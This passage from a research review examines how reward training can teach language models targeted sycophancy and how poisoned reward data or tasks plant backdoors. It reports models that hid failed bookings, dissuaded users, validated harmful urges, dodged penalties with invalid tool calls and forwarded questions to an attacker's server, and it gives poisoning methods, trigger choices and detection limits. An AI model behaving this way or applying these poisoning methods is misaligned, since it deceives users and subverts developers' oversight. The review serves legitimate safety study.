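To counter this, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round, using two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when these supplied 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, probably because the safety examples did not include the cue. A model can score well on both kinds of data by refusing dangerous requests from people it knows nothing about while still encouraging users whose notes contain the relevant trait.

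Another option is to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried a general question about harm, a list of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as negative examples. Each reduced harmful behaviour in some environments, but none was clearly the best.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter's judge removed most of the blatant cases, and the conversations that passed were much milder. Yet the model learned to produce openly harmful answers from these borderline examples, presumably because the highest-rated ones still leaned towards indulging the user.

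In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often failed to flag this, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. Users might never notice this behaviour either, whereas they would soon have discovered that a booking didn't exist.

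Standard tests missed most of the change. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, one in which the user suggests an answer to a quiz question and one in which the user asks for feedback on work they like or dislike. They also ran a toxicity test in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often changed little, even for models trained with only gameable users. A model that agrees with someone's plan to steal does not necessarily agree with a wrong quiz answer, so the tests partly measured a different behavior.

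When 2% of users were gameable, the remaining differences from the original model disappeared. General tests contain no notes about dependent users, so the cue never appears. Adding safety data made some scores better than before, but the behaviour continued in therapy-talk, so the scores could falsely reassure a developer. A judge model recognised the blatant cases when it saw conversations like those from training, but an outside evaluator would not usually have access to such conversations.

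A behaviour can be confined to certain users and still spread across many tasks. This one carried over to topics the model had not seen in training, and sometimes to other environments. For example, a model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

This evidence is limited because no real person gave any of the feedback. The simulated users were usually copies of the model in training, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

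Their main reply is the 2% result. If a small minority is enough, the argument holds even if only a few real users approve of harmful answers, and people do reward flattery or give good ratings before they can see the harm. They also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

This reply is persuasive that gameable users exist, but less persuasive that a model could easily find them. In the simulation, all gameable users shared a trait that appeared in the prompt, and they consistently approved of the same kind of answer. Real users rate few answers, often for unrelated reasons, and those who reward bad advice may have little else in common. The 2% also refers to users in conversations about harmful urges, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. A weaker and noisier link between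 trait and reward would make targeting slower to learn and less precise. However, commercial models train on far more conversations, and the favourite-colour result suggests that almost any regularity is enough for a model to learn targeting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that user approval can cause trouble outside a simulation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had changed the system prompt by 27 April, and on 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version.

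OpenAI initially blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. When a developer adds rewards together, a new one can change which answer has the highest total, even if the old ones stay in place.

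OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured user approval, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to win that approval. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

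This account is also observational. OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. It also did not say whether the sycophancy was concentrated among users with particular profiles, as in the Williams experiment, or affected everyone about equally. It did say that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most sycophancy was present before preference training, so user ratings could have amplified existing sycophancy rather than created it.

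### What happens when real users supply the reward

Meta ran a more controlled test on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when users would give a message the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which only about one message in 1,000 receives. They then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model differed only in the weight given to the Love score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

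| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Goodbyes became more common because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye even when a conversation wasn't ending. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye to users who had typed gibberish, and repeated it turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Like the goblins, "bye" was a surface feature that was associated with approval in one context and then appeared in others.

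Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People had already been leaving the most love reactions in these kinds of conversation, so the pattern does not show that the model had singled out particular users, which Han and colleagues did not test. But because they assigned users at random and varied only the weight, their study is much better evidence of cause and effect than OpenAI's account of either the goblins or the GPT-4o update.

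A coding model learned a more targeted habit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the makers of the Cursor code editor trained their Composer model on live users' reactions, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Composer has to call tools to edit code, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it a negative reward, so the cue was the task's difficulty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The team responded by counting invalid calls as failures and changing the reward for edits. This is evidence that live feedback can produce such habits, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how common either became.

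Whether real users favour agreement depends on what they ask about. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers validated the user in three collections of human preferences. They calculated a margin for each collection, which is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin was 8.6 percentage points overall, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a dispute with another person. In such cases, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, which records the choices of crowdworkers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

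A reward model trained on the Arena votes could therefore learn to validate people mainly when they are justifying themselves, which general tests of factual agreement would not detect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as the newsletter Interconnects also suggested after the GPT-4o rollback. The Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their instructions, their topics and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of who rates the answers.

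Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether information about a user works as a cue in existing models. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation from a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. Personal context seems to make models more agreeable, whether or not it describes the right person. Models therefore already respond to the kind of notes that Williams and colleagues used, though these results don't show that reward training caused the effect.

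### What might decide whether a behaviour spreads

The goblins and the targeted advice differed in how training treated the behaviour without the cue. In therapy-talk, independent users gave low ratings to answers that encouraged their urges, so the model earned the most reward by telling the groups apart. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that any reward discouraged goblins outside the Nerdy personality. A model that mentioned them everywhere would have lost little reward, so training put little pressure on it to confine them to that personality. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a behaviour with a cue and penalised it without. Its rate rose from 8% to 82% with the cue and barely changed on plain requests.

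A penalty can confine a behaviour to conversations that contain a cue only if the model can recognise that cue. When Williams and colleagues gave both groups of users the same opening message, a fifth of the conversations with users who did not want harmful advice still turned harmful. Favourite colours were a better cue than tone or character because they separated the users cleanly.

The similarity between the training prompt and ordinary use may also matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when no one specifies another, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default would then change this shared persona, and the trained behaviour would appear under many other prompts. To test this, they fine-tuned two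 small models on four behaviours, including mentions of goblins, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the trained behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of answers with that prompt and in 39% with other prompts. They then added a penalty for changing how the model answered with no system prompt. The rate fell to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly to 61% under the training prompt. The penalty mostly confined the habit to the training prompt without requiring a list of every context where it was unwelcome. Inoculation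 prompting is meant to do the same by changing the training prompt.

Goblin training under a playful mentor prompt, the nearest match to Nerdy, spread much less beyond that prompt. The rate was 62 percentage points higher with the prompt than without it. The apparent conflict with what OpenAI saw comes from a difference in measurement. OpenAI reported proportional growth, and a tenfold rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, for example, is an increase of only 0.09 percentage points.

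Training history may also affect how closely a new habit stays tied to the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The sycophancy spread further than it did without the earlier training, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 21 points to 7. A commercial model goes through many such stages, so new habits may spread more in it than in a fresh copy. These experiments used imitation of examples and fixed system prompts, and we don't yet know whether the same holds for cues that emerge during a conversation, such as a user's tone.

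## Can someone plant a trigger by tampering with the reward data?

In the Williams experiment, the model learned to target users who approved of bad advice, though nobody had designed a trigger. An attacker could plant one deliberately by making a behaviour earn reward only when a chosen cue is present. The attacker wouldn't need access to the training program, because many people contribute the data that determine the rewards. In RLHF, the reward model learns from human comparisons, which a dishonest rater can corrupt. RLVR uses no raters, but it needs thousands of tasks, and an attacker can add some on which bad behaviour passes the check.

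### A secret word that reverses the reward

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the founding experiment on tampering with human comparisons. The attacker is a rater whose job is to write harmful requests and mark which of two answers is less harmful. The attacker adds a secret word, "SUDO", to some of the requests and, for those, marks the more harmful answer as the less harmful one. The aim is a model that complies with harmful requests on any topic when they contain the secret word, but otherwise refuses them as usual.

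Collecting new comparisons would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered a public dataset from Anthropic with about 42,500 of them. They added the word to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then trained reward models based on LLaMA-2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, and tested them on about 2,200 other pairs. In the results for the smaller version, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the less harmful answer gets the higher score:

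| Share of comparisons poisoned | Approximate number | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Just 212 altered comparisons made the reward model favour the harmful answer in most pairs with the trigger. The larger version's accuracy on these pairs fell from 76.3% to 45.1%. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering. A reward model that reversed all its judgements would score about 26%, so the reversal is nearly complete when 5% of the data is poisoned, and further poisoning adds little. Six other triggers, from a single dollar sign to a long invented word, worked about as well.

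### Why the final model is harder to change

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train chat models with PPO, and tested the chat models on 224 requests with and without the trigger. When they had picked the comparisons to poison at random, the backdoor appeared in both sizes of chat model only once the poisoned share reached 5%, ten times the share that misled the reward model. The trigger then worked even on topics absent from training, while answers without it stayed about as harmless as before on average.

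The gap probably has several causes. At 0.5%, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher in only 57% of pairs with the trigger, and by a smaller margin than at higher shares. Under the reweighting formula, a small difference in reward produces a small change in behaviour.

The attacker also has less control over PPO than over the comparisons, because they cannot write or label the answers used in PPO. A model that has just learned to imitate harmless answers may seldom produce a harmful one for the reward to reinforce. If only one prompt in 200 carries the trigger, the model has few chances to produce one, and training on the other 199 pushes the same weights towards harmless answers.

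The experiment did not separate these causes, but the number of times the trigger appeared in training can't be the whole explanation. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded if PPO went through the prompts twice. The backdoor was still weaker than after a single pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more prompts with the trigger in total. Poisoning 3% was also enough when all the poisoned requests concerned one topic, murder, but the trigger then worked mainly on that topic.

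Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF withstands small attacks because it already has to cope with raters who often disagree. They call RLHF surprisingly robust and think that tampering with 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker.

Reward training produced a trigger that worked on new requests, but imitating the same poisoned data through SFT alone did not.

The quality of the models limits what we can conclude. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print, the unpoisoned models answer several requests with "Sorry, what?", and the models with 10% poisoning often reply with only an ellipsis when the trigger is absent. Such answers may not lower a harmlessness score, but any user would notice them. Rando and Tramèr also measure the backdoor's strength by the average score from a clean reward model, not by an attack success rate, so it is hard to compare with later results.

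The attack also depends on how the developer handles the data. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the prompts from the comparisons. If PPO used other prompts, the trigger would never appear in them, and the model would have little chance to learn from the corrupted part of the reward.

### Longer answers to "How" questions

A word like "SUDO" is conspicuous in a dataset. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack that adds no text. The attacker only swaps labels, and the trigger is a question that begins with "How", as many prompts already do. The planted behaviour is a longer answer, which costs more where companies charge by the token.

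Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, selects pairs in which swapping the labels would favour a much longer answer but make little difference to safety. They swapped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on the resulting reward.

The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained one to 70.15% of prompts with the trigger and 54.37% of prompts without it. These percentages count answers that are only one token longer, so they are not attack success rates. Average lengths, which are easier to interpret, rose from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger and from 62 to 71 without it. The increase without the trigger was more than half as large as the increase with it, even though the attack was not supposed to affect those prompts.

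The share of pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher rose from 33% to 65% with the trigger, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% without it. The leakage therefore seems to have arisen during PPO, probably because the language model uses the same weights for all prompts. Many requests can also be phrased with or without an opening "How" and mean the same thing, so the model may have had difficulty learning to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

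RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers on prompts without the trigger from 8.5% to 14.3%, which could expose the attack. The method also assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset and pick the best labels to swap, which an ordinary rater could not do. When Wang and colleagues swapped labels at random among the longer-answer pairs, answers to "How" questions grew by only about two tokens.

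### Poisoning methods that use no reward model

With DPO and its relatives, a swapped label acts on the model directly. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes poisoning easier. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning a random 10% of the data affected DPO and PPO to a similar degree.

The choice of examples made a larger difference. In a backdoor attack on Mistral 7B, the same work compared random pairs with pairs selected by a score derived from DPO, using a clean reward model to measure the damage. Poisoning 1% of the data with selected pairs caused damage of 3.59, more than twice the 1.57 from poisoning 5% at random. At 0.5% and below, neither method did much damage. Rando and Tramèr had gained little from selecting the most harmful conversations, so the selection criterion seems to matter. Their 5% threshold is therefore not a safe lower limit when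 the attacker knows the training method.

Models trained without a reward model can also learn a preference but not consistently act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models using DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Both learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but produced such answers only some of the time on new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards the difference in likelihood between the two answers in a pair, which training can widen by making the rejected answer much less likely without making the chosen one likely enough to appear. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied the secret-word attack to DPO, KTO and two similar methods, and likewise questioned how robust they are.

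### Poisoning tasks that a program checks

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding prompts to the training data, without changing the checking program. They mixed 200 poisoned prompts into training sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, about 2% of the data on average.

Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable task with a harmful request so that the model could earn the task reward only if it did not refuse. The program graded the task correctly but ignored the rest of the answer, so the model lost no reward for complying with the harmful request.

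The attack relies on the model already giving some harmful answers. Before training, the five models that Guo and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 9% and 25% of requests that carried the trigger. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt. If each answer has a 12% chance of complying, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the eight does. If a compliant answer also solves the task, training reinforces it over the refusals.

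After training on the mixed data, the models gave harmful answers to 60.5–76.3% of requests with the trigger, compared with 10.7–25.8% for models trained on the same tasks without the poison. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models differed by at most 0.6 points on a safety score that Guo and colleagues call "clean accuracy", and by at most 1.4 points on the tasks themselves. A developer who checked only the usual scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

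The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the training set. With the same number, the attack worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues found the same for poisoned documents in pretraining. In RLHF, however, the share seems to matter, probably because poisoned comparisons first have to outweigh clean ones in the reward model. When a program assigns the reward instead, it gives the full reward on a poisoned task no matter how many clean tasks the training set contains.

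Guo and colleagues also compared their attack with poisoned SFT, using Qwen2.5-3B and 200 poisoned examples for each:

| Measure | Original model | Poisoned SFT | Poisoned RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, requests like those in training | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success, other kinds of harmful task | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
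| Attack success after the CleanGen defence | 13.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| Attack success after the CROW defence | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Planting the backdoor took fewer examples with SFT, where 50 worked about as well as 200 did in RLVR. But the RLVR backdoor generalised much further, did less damage to ordinary safety and held up better against two defences designed for backdoors. RLHF was the hardest of the three to poison in this comparison. Rando and Tramèr had also found that backdoors generalised further with PPO than with SFT. Reward training probably has this effect because it reinforces any form of compliance the model produces, while imitation ties the trigger to particular answers.

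After mathematics training, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on a small reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The rate was slightly higher when the model reasoned at length before answering.

The trigger is a long set of instructions that works as a weak jailbreak even without poisoning. On one benchmark, it raised harmful answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18%, and poisoning raised them further to 59%. PAP, an existing jailbreak method based on persuasion, reached 76% on the same benchmark with the unpoisoned model. For models this easy to jailbreak, the backdoor adds little to what an attacker can already do. It would be more useful against a well-defended model, which Guo and colleagues did not test, but such a model would also comply less often during training, so the reward would have less compliance to amplify.

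A related attack targets coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), poisoned tasks favoured a permissive way of loading data files, and the agents later used it in unrelated work where a safe method would have worked. Tasks that rewarded an outright backdoor were much less effective, and on one of the three platforms they failed entirely, even though the agents correctly identified the missing backdoor as the reason for their low scores. Bad habits that resemble ordinary programming may be easier to plant than openly malicious ones.

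### Who could insert the data?

Paid raters have the most direct access to human comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers, so one dishonest rater would have controlled everything the secret-word attack needs. The difficulty is corrupting enough comparisons, since 5% is about 2,100 in that dataset but 50,000 in a set of a million, which would take a large group or one very active account.

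Users can also supply rewards if a developer trains on their reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings and Meta with hearts. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, points out that attackers without inside access could prompt a public chatbot to give undesirable answers and then react positively to them. In the Williams experiment, 2% of users were enough to influence the model when they all rewarded the same kind of answer. Coordinated accounts could reward answers at least as consistently, though a developer can look for accounts that behave alike.

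Task sets for RLVR are probably the easiest target. Lai and colleagues write that developers combine sources such as public datasets, crowdsourced labels, web text and machine-generated examples, and that researchers have shown each of these can be poisoned. Someone could publish a useful collection of mathematics problems that includes 200 poisoned ones. A company that writes its own tasks, or buys them from a supplier it audits, is less exposed.

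Instead of tampering with a developer's training data, an attacker can also offer a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that already contains a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attacker trains a coding model with SFT and then GRPO, and uses its scores on ordinary coding benchmarks to judge how well the attack is hidden. A separate problem is that a developer who starts from such a checkpoint may strengthen the trigger without adding any poisoned data.

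Microsoft treats poisoned data and poisoned checkpoints as supply-chain risks, meaning the harm arrives inside a component the victim chose to use. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how either can lead to remote code execution through a coding agent, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. The stakes are higher than in the chat experiments because a coding agent can carry out a harmful action itself, without needing a person to act on its answer.

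Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any training data. Frontier agents could detect the edits. Microsoft has not seen the technique in real use, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026). The attacks on reward data described here are also researchers' experiments, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

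### What would data checks catch?

Searching for harmful prompts would do little to protect RLHF because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, the comparisons normally include harmful requests, which safety training needs. A search for unusual strings that recur across prompts would probably find "SUDO", but not "How". *GREAT* (2025) makes triggers even harder to search for by building them from emotional language instead of a fixed string.

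Checking the labels is more promising. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop a lone rater from pairing a trigger with a false label. A developer could also have some comparisons relabelled and look for prompts or raters with many reversals. In the RankPoison data, 5% of all labels were swapped, all of them on prompts containing the trigger. Those prompts made up less than a quarter of the data, so at least one in five of their labels was wrong. But RankPoison favours pairs that are close in safety, where honest raters might disagree anyway.

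Automatic filtering did not work well in its only test. Wang and colleagues used a version of the attack without a trigger and removed the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fit worst. The share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%. Harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, presumably because the filter also removed untampered comparisons that were useful for safety.

Poisoned RLVR tasks should be much easier to find, because a harmful request doesn't belong in a set of mathematics problems. A filter for harmful content could flag it, and Guo and colleagues concede that their long trigger is easier to detect than a short one, even when disguised. Developers could also read a random sample of the data. If 2% of prompts are bad, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 200 bad prompts were enough in a set of a million, the same chance would require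 a sample of about 15,000, but Guo and colleagues used no task set larger than 13,000. Developers can also screen the logged rollouts for harmful answers, since this kind of attack works only if the model produces such answers during training and is rewarded for them.

Signatures and malware scans don't show whether a model's training data were tampered with. *AI Integrity* recommends signing checkpoints and verifying where they came from at each stage, which guards against someone swapping in another model. But a signature can be valid even if the model was trained on tampered data. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which malware scanners can catch, from a backdoor that the model has learned. A learned backdoor is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so there is no malicious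 code for a scanner to find.

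## Can clean reward training strengthen a trigger planted earlier?

Reward training can strengthen a backdoor even when nobody has tampered with the reward data. If a planted behaviour helps the model score well, training reinforces it. Lai and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had learned from poisoned SFT examples to send questions to an outside server. The models did this in at most 0.2% of answers before reward training and in 40–98% of answers to training questions afterwards, although the questions, the scoring and the training program were all clean.

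### A server that knows the answers

The attacker controls a few SFT examples and a server that Lai and colleagues call the oracle. In each poisoned example, the assistant uses a command-line tool to send the user's question to the server, then bases its answer on the reply. The other SFT examples are ordinary mathematics, multiple-choice and database questions.

The server looked up each question in a table of published answers and passed anything it couldn't find to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table covered every question in the reward training and the tests. A real attacker's table would have gaps, but the attacker could still collect many of the answers, because developers often train on public datasets.

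Lai and colleagues ran the reward training with GRPO on clean questions, using 2,000 from each of five public datasets in the basic set-up. The prompts contained only the question, with no mention of tools, so the model could have learned to call the server only from the poisoned examples. The training environment did let the model run commands and reach the internet, as environments for training agents often do.

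The attacker receives a copy of every question the model forwards, along with any system prompt. This could expose a company's private tasks during training and what users type after release.

### From almost no calls to almost nothing else

In the simplest version there is no trigger, and the poisoned examples teach the model to call the server whatever the question.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
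|---|---|---|
| When calls began to climb | After step 144 | Around step 40 |
| Calls on training questions | Near 100% by step 300 | About 98% |
| Calls on held-out questions | About 20% by step 600 | About 13% |
| Final accuracy on held-out questions | About 30% | About 30% |

In three further runs on Haiku, with 100 poisoned examples each, the calls rose sharply every time but reached only 40–65% of answers to training questions. The timing of the rise also varied.

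The held-out questions came from two datasets that neither training stage had used. Qwen's accuracy on them rose from about 10% to 30%. Calls to the server could account for most of this rise without any gain in reasoning, because the server's table included the answers to these questions too. If Qwen called the server on 20% of them and got 10% of the rest right on its own, its accuracy would be 28%.

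The habit only partly carried over to the held-out questions because they looked different from the training questions. In a separate experiment, Lai and colleagues added two harder datasets to the reward training, and this gap narrowed in most set-ups. Varied training data is useful to developers, but it also helps a planted habit spread to new kinds of questions.

### Why calling the server pays

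Under GRPO, a call gains an advantage when it succeeds and the model's own attempts at the same question fail. On Qwen, this advantage gap appeared around step 80 and peaked near step 175. It narrowed after step 200 because most answers in each group were by then calls and scored about the same.

Lai and colleagues regard this order, in which the gap opens before the calls increase, as causal evidence. The order fits their explanation, but the reported numbers don't quite match each other. They write that Qwen made no calls in the first 144 steps, but calls can't have had an advantage from step 80 if there were none. With the batch size they list, each step has 64 answers, so a single call would have shown up as 1.6%. Perhaps the logging missed occasional calls, or the two curves come from different runs. They do not report a more direct test, which would make the server return wrong answers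 and check whether the habit still grows.

Accuracy during training is stronger evidence. In another Qwen run, with 500 poisoned examples, the share of answers in which the model called the server rose from 2% to 97%, while accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%. At step 96, the model called the server in 81% of answers. If all of those answers were correct and the model got 44% of the others right, its accuracy would be about 90%. Its measured accuracy was 91%, so almost all of the improvement came from the server, which a developer could not have seen from the accuracy curve alone.

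Researchers are starting to measure such pressures more generally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for working out which parts of training make a given trait more common.

### What the attack needs

The attack works only if the planted behaviour raises the reward. A trigger that doesn't affect the score might survive training, but the reward would not strengthen it in this way. The server must also stay reachable for the whole run, so a training environment without internet access would stop the attack. The questions in reward training must also partly resemble those in the poisoned examples. Lai and colleagues concede that few attackers could both poison an earlier stage and keep a server running within the model's reach.

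The behaviour must also appear often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Lai and colleagues ran the same 600 steps on a second Qwen checkpoint trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples, and the calls never became common. They give that share as 2%, which seems inconsistent with their statement that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the SFT data, so the figure can't be used as a threshold.

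*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) suggests what determines the outcome, using much smaller models trained from scratch on simple puzzles, such as opening a locked chest. A key usually works, but on a few chests it never does, so after two failures it is better to try the other tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining data showed this switch, then rewarded the models for solving puzzles.

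When the switch was rare, most runs learned it either for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups containing at least one answer that switched and won. When about 10 such groups were expected, one run in ten learned it. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

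The number of groups matters more than the number of successes because a second success in the same group adds little. For the same total number of attempts, runs with larger groups had fewer groups and learned the switch less often. Longer runs have more groups, so they are more likely to learn it. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much.

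This would explain why the results on Qwen stayed flat for a long time before rising, and why the weak checkpoint showed no rise, though it might have in a longer run.

A rough calculation suggests that a test before reward training can miss a habit that the training would strengthen. At the batch size that Lai and colleagues list, 600 steps contain 9,600 groups of four answers. If the model calls the server in about 0.09% of answers and every call wins, about 35 groups would contain a winning call. That was the threshold for a habit to take off in puzzle models with at most 85 million weights, and it could be very different for Qwen. A test of 500 questions, the largest that Lai and colleagues used, would miss a habit that rare 63% of the time. Even a single call in 500 questions gives a measured rate of 0.2%, so a result "near zero" could come from a habit that would take off or from one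 that would not.

### A trigger that is already in the clean data

A model that calls the server on every question is easy to catch, so Lai and colleagues also tied the calls to a trigger. The trigger had to appear in the clean reward data, since otherwise training would never reinforce the triggered behaviour. This rules out a secret phrase like "Quartz ledger:". The attacker needs a phrase that is common in the datasets developers use for later training but rare in the wider text used for pretraining, where the model might already have learned to associate it with something else. The attacker can use public datasets to find such phrases.

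The trigger was a standard instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no explanation. On held-out questions with the trigger, Qwen's call rate rose from about 1% to 30% by step 220, and without it the rate stayed at zero. Haiku's rate with the trigger stayed near its starting level for about 50 steps, then jumped to around 73% by step 100. Without the trigger, it was about 7% throughout. Haiku's 73% may not come from held-out questions, because Lai and colleagues elsewhere summarise their held-out rates as 13–30%.

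The difference in false-trigger rates made the backdoor much easier to notice on Haiku than on Qwen. A developer who tested Qwen on ordinary questions without the instruction would have seen no calls, but a random sample of 100 such questions on Haiku would almost certainly have produced at least one call.

The trigger also reduced the amount of poison needed. On Qwen, the backdoor took hold at 40–45 poisoned examples, compared with about 3,000 for the version without a trigger. Lai and colleagues suggest that the version without a trigger has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer directly on every question, while the version with a trigger has to do so on only a few. These counts are not firm limits. In other runs with a trigger, 30 examples were enough for Qwen and nine for Haiku, and the behavior also took hold without a trigger in the run with 500 examples.

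### Why some triggers leaked

Before choosing the instruction, Lai and colleagues compared nine candidate triggers on Qwen. They trained a separate poisoned model for each trigger and measured its call rate before any reward training. The habit was much stronger in these models than in the nearly dormant ones described above, so their high call rates do not come from amplification.

| Kind of trigger | Calls with the trigger | Calls without it |
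|---|---|---|
| Formatted task instructions and headers | 94–95% | 0–18% |
| Fragments of medical case notes | Not given in the text | 28–29% |
| No trigger in the poisoned examples | Not applicable | 32% |

With the medical fragments, the model called the server on ordinary questions almost as often as a model whose poisoned examples had no trigger, so it had mostly learned to call the server whether or not the trigger was present.

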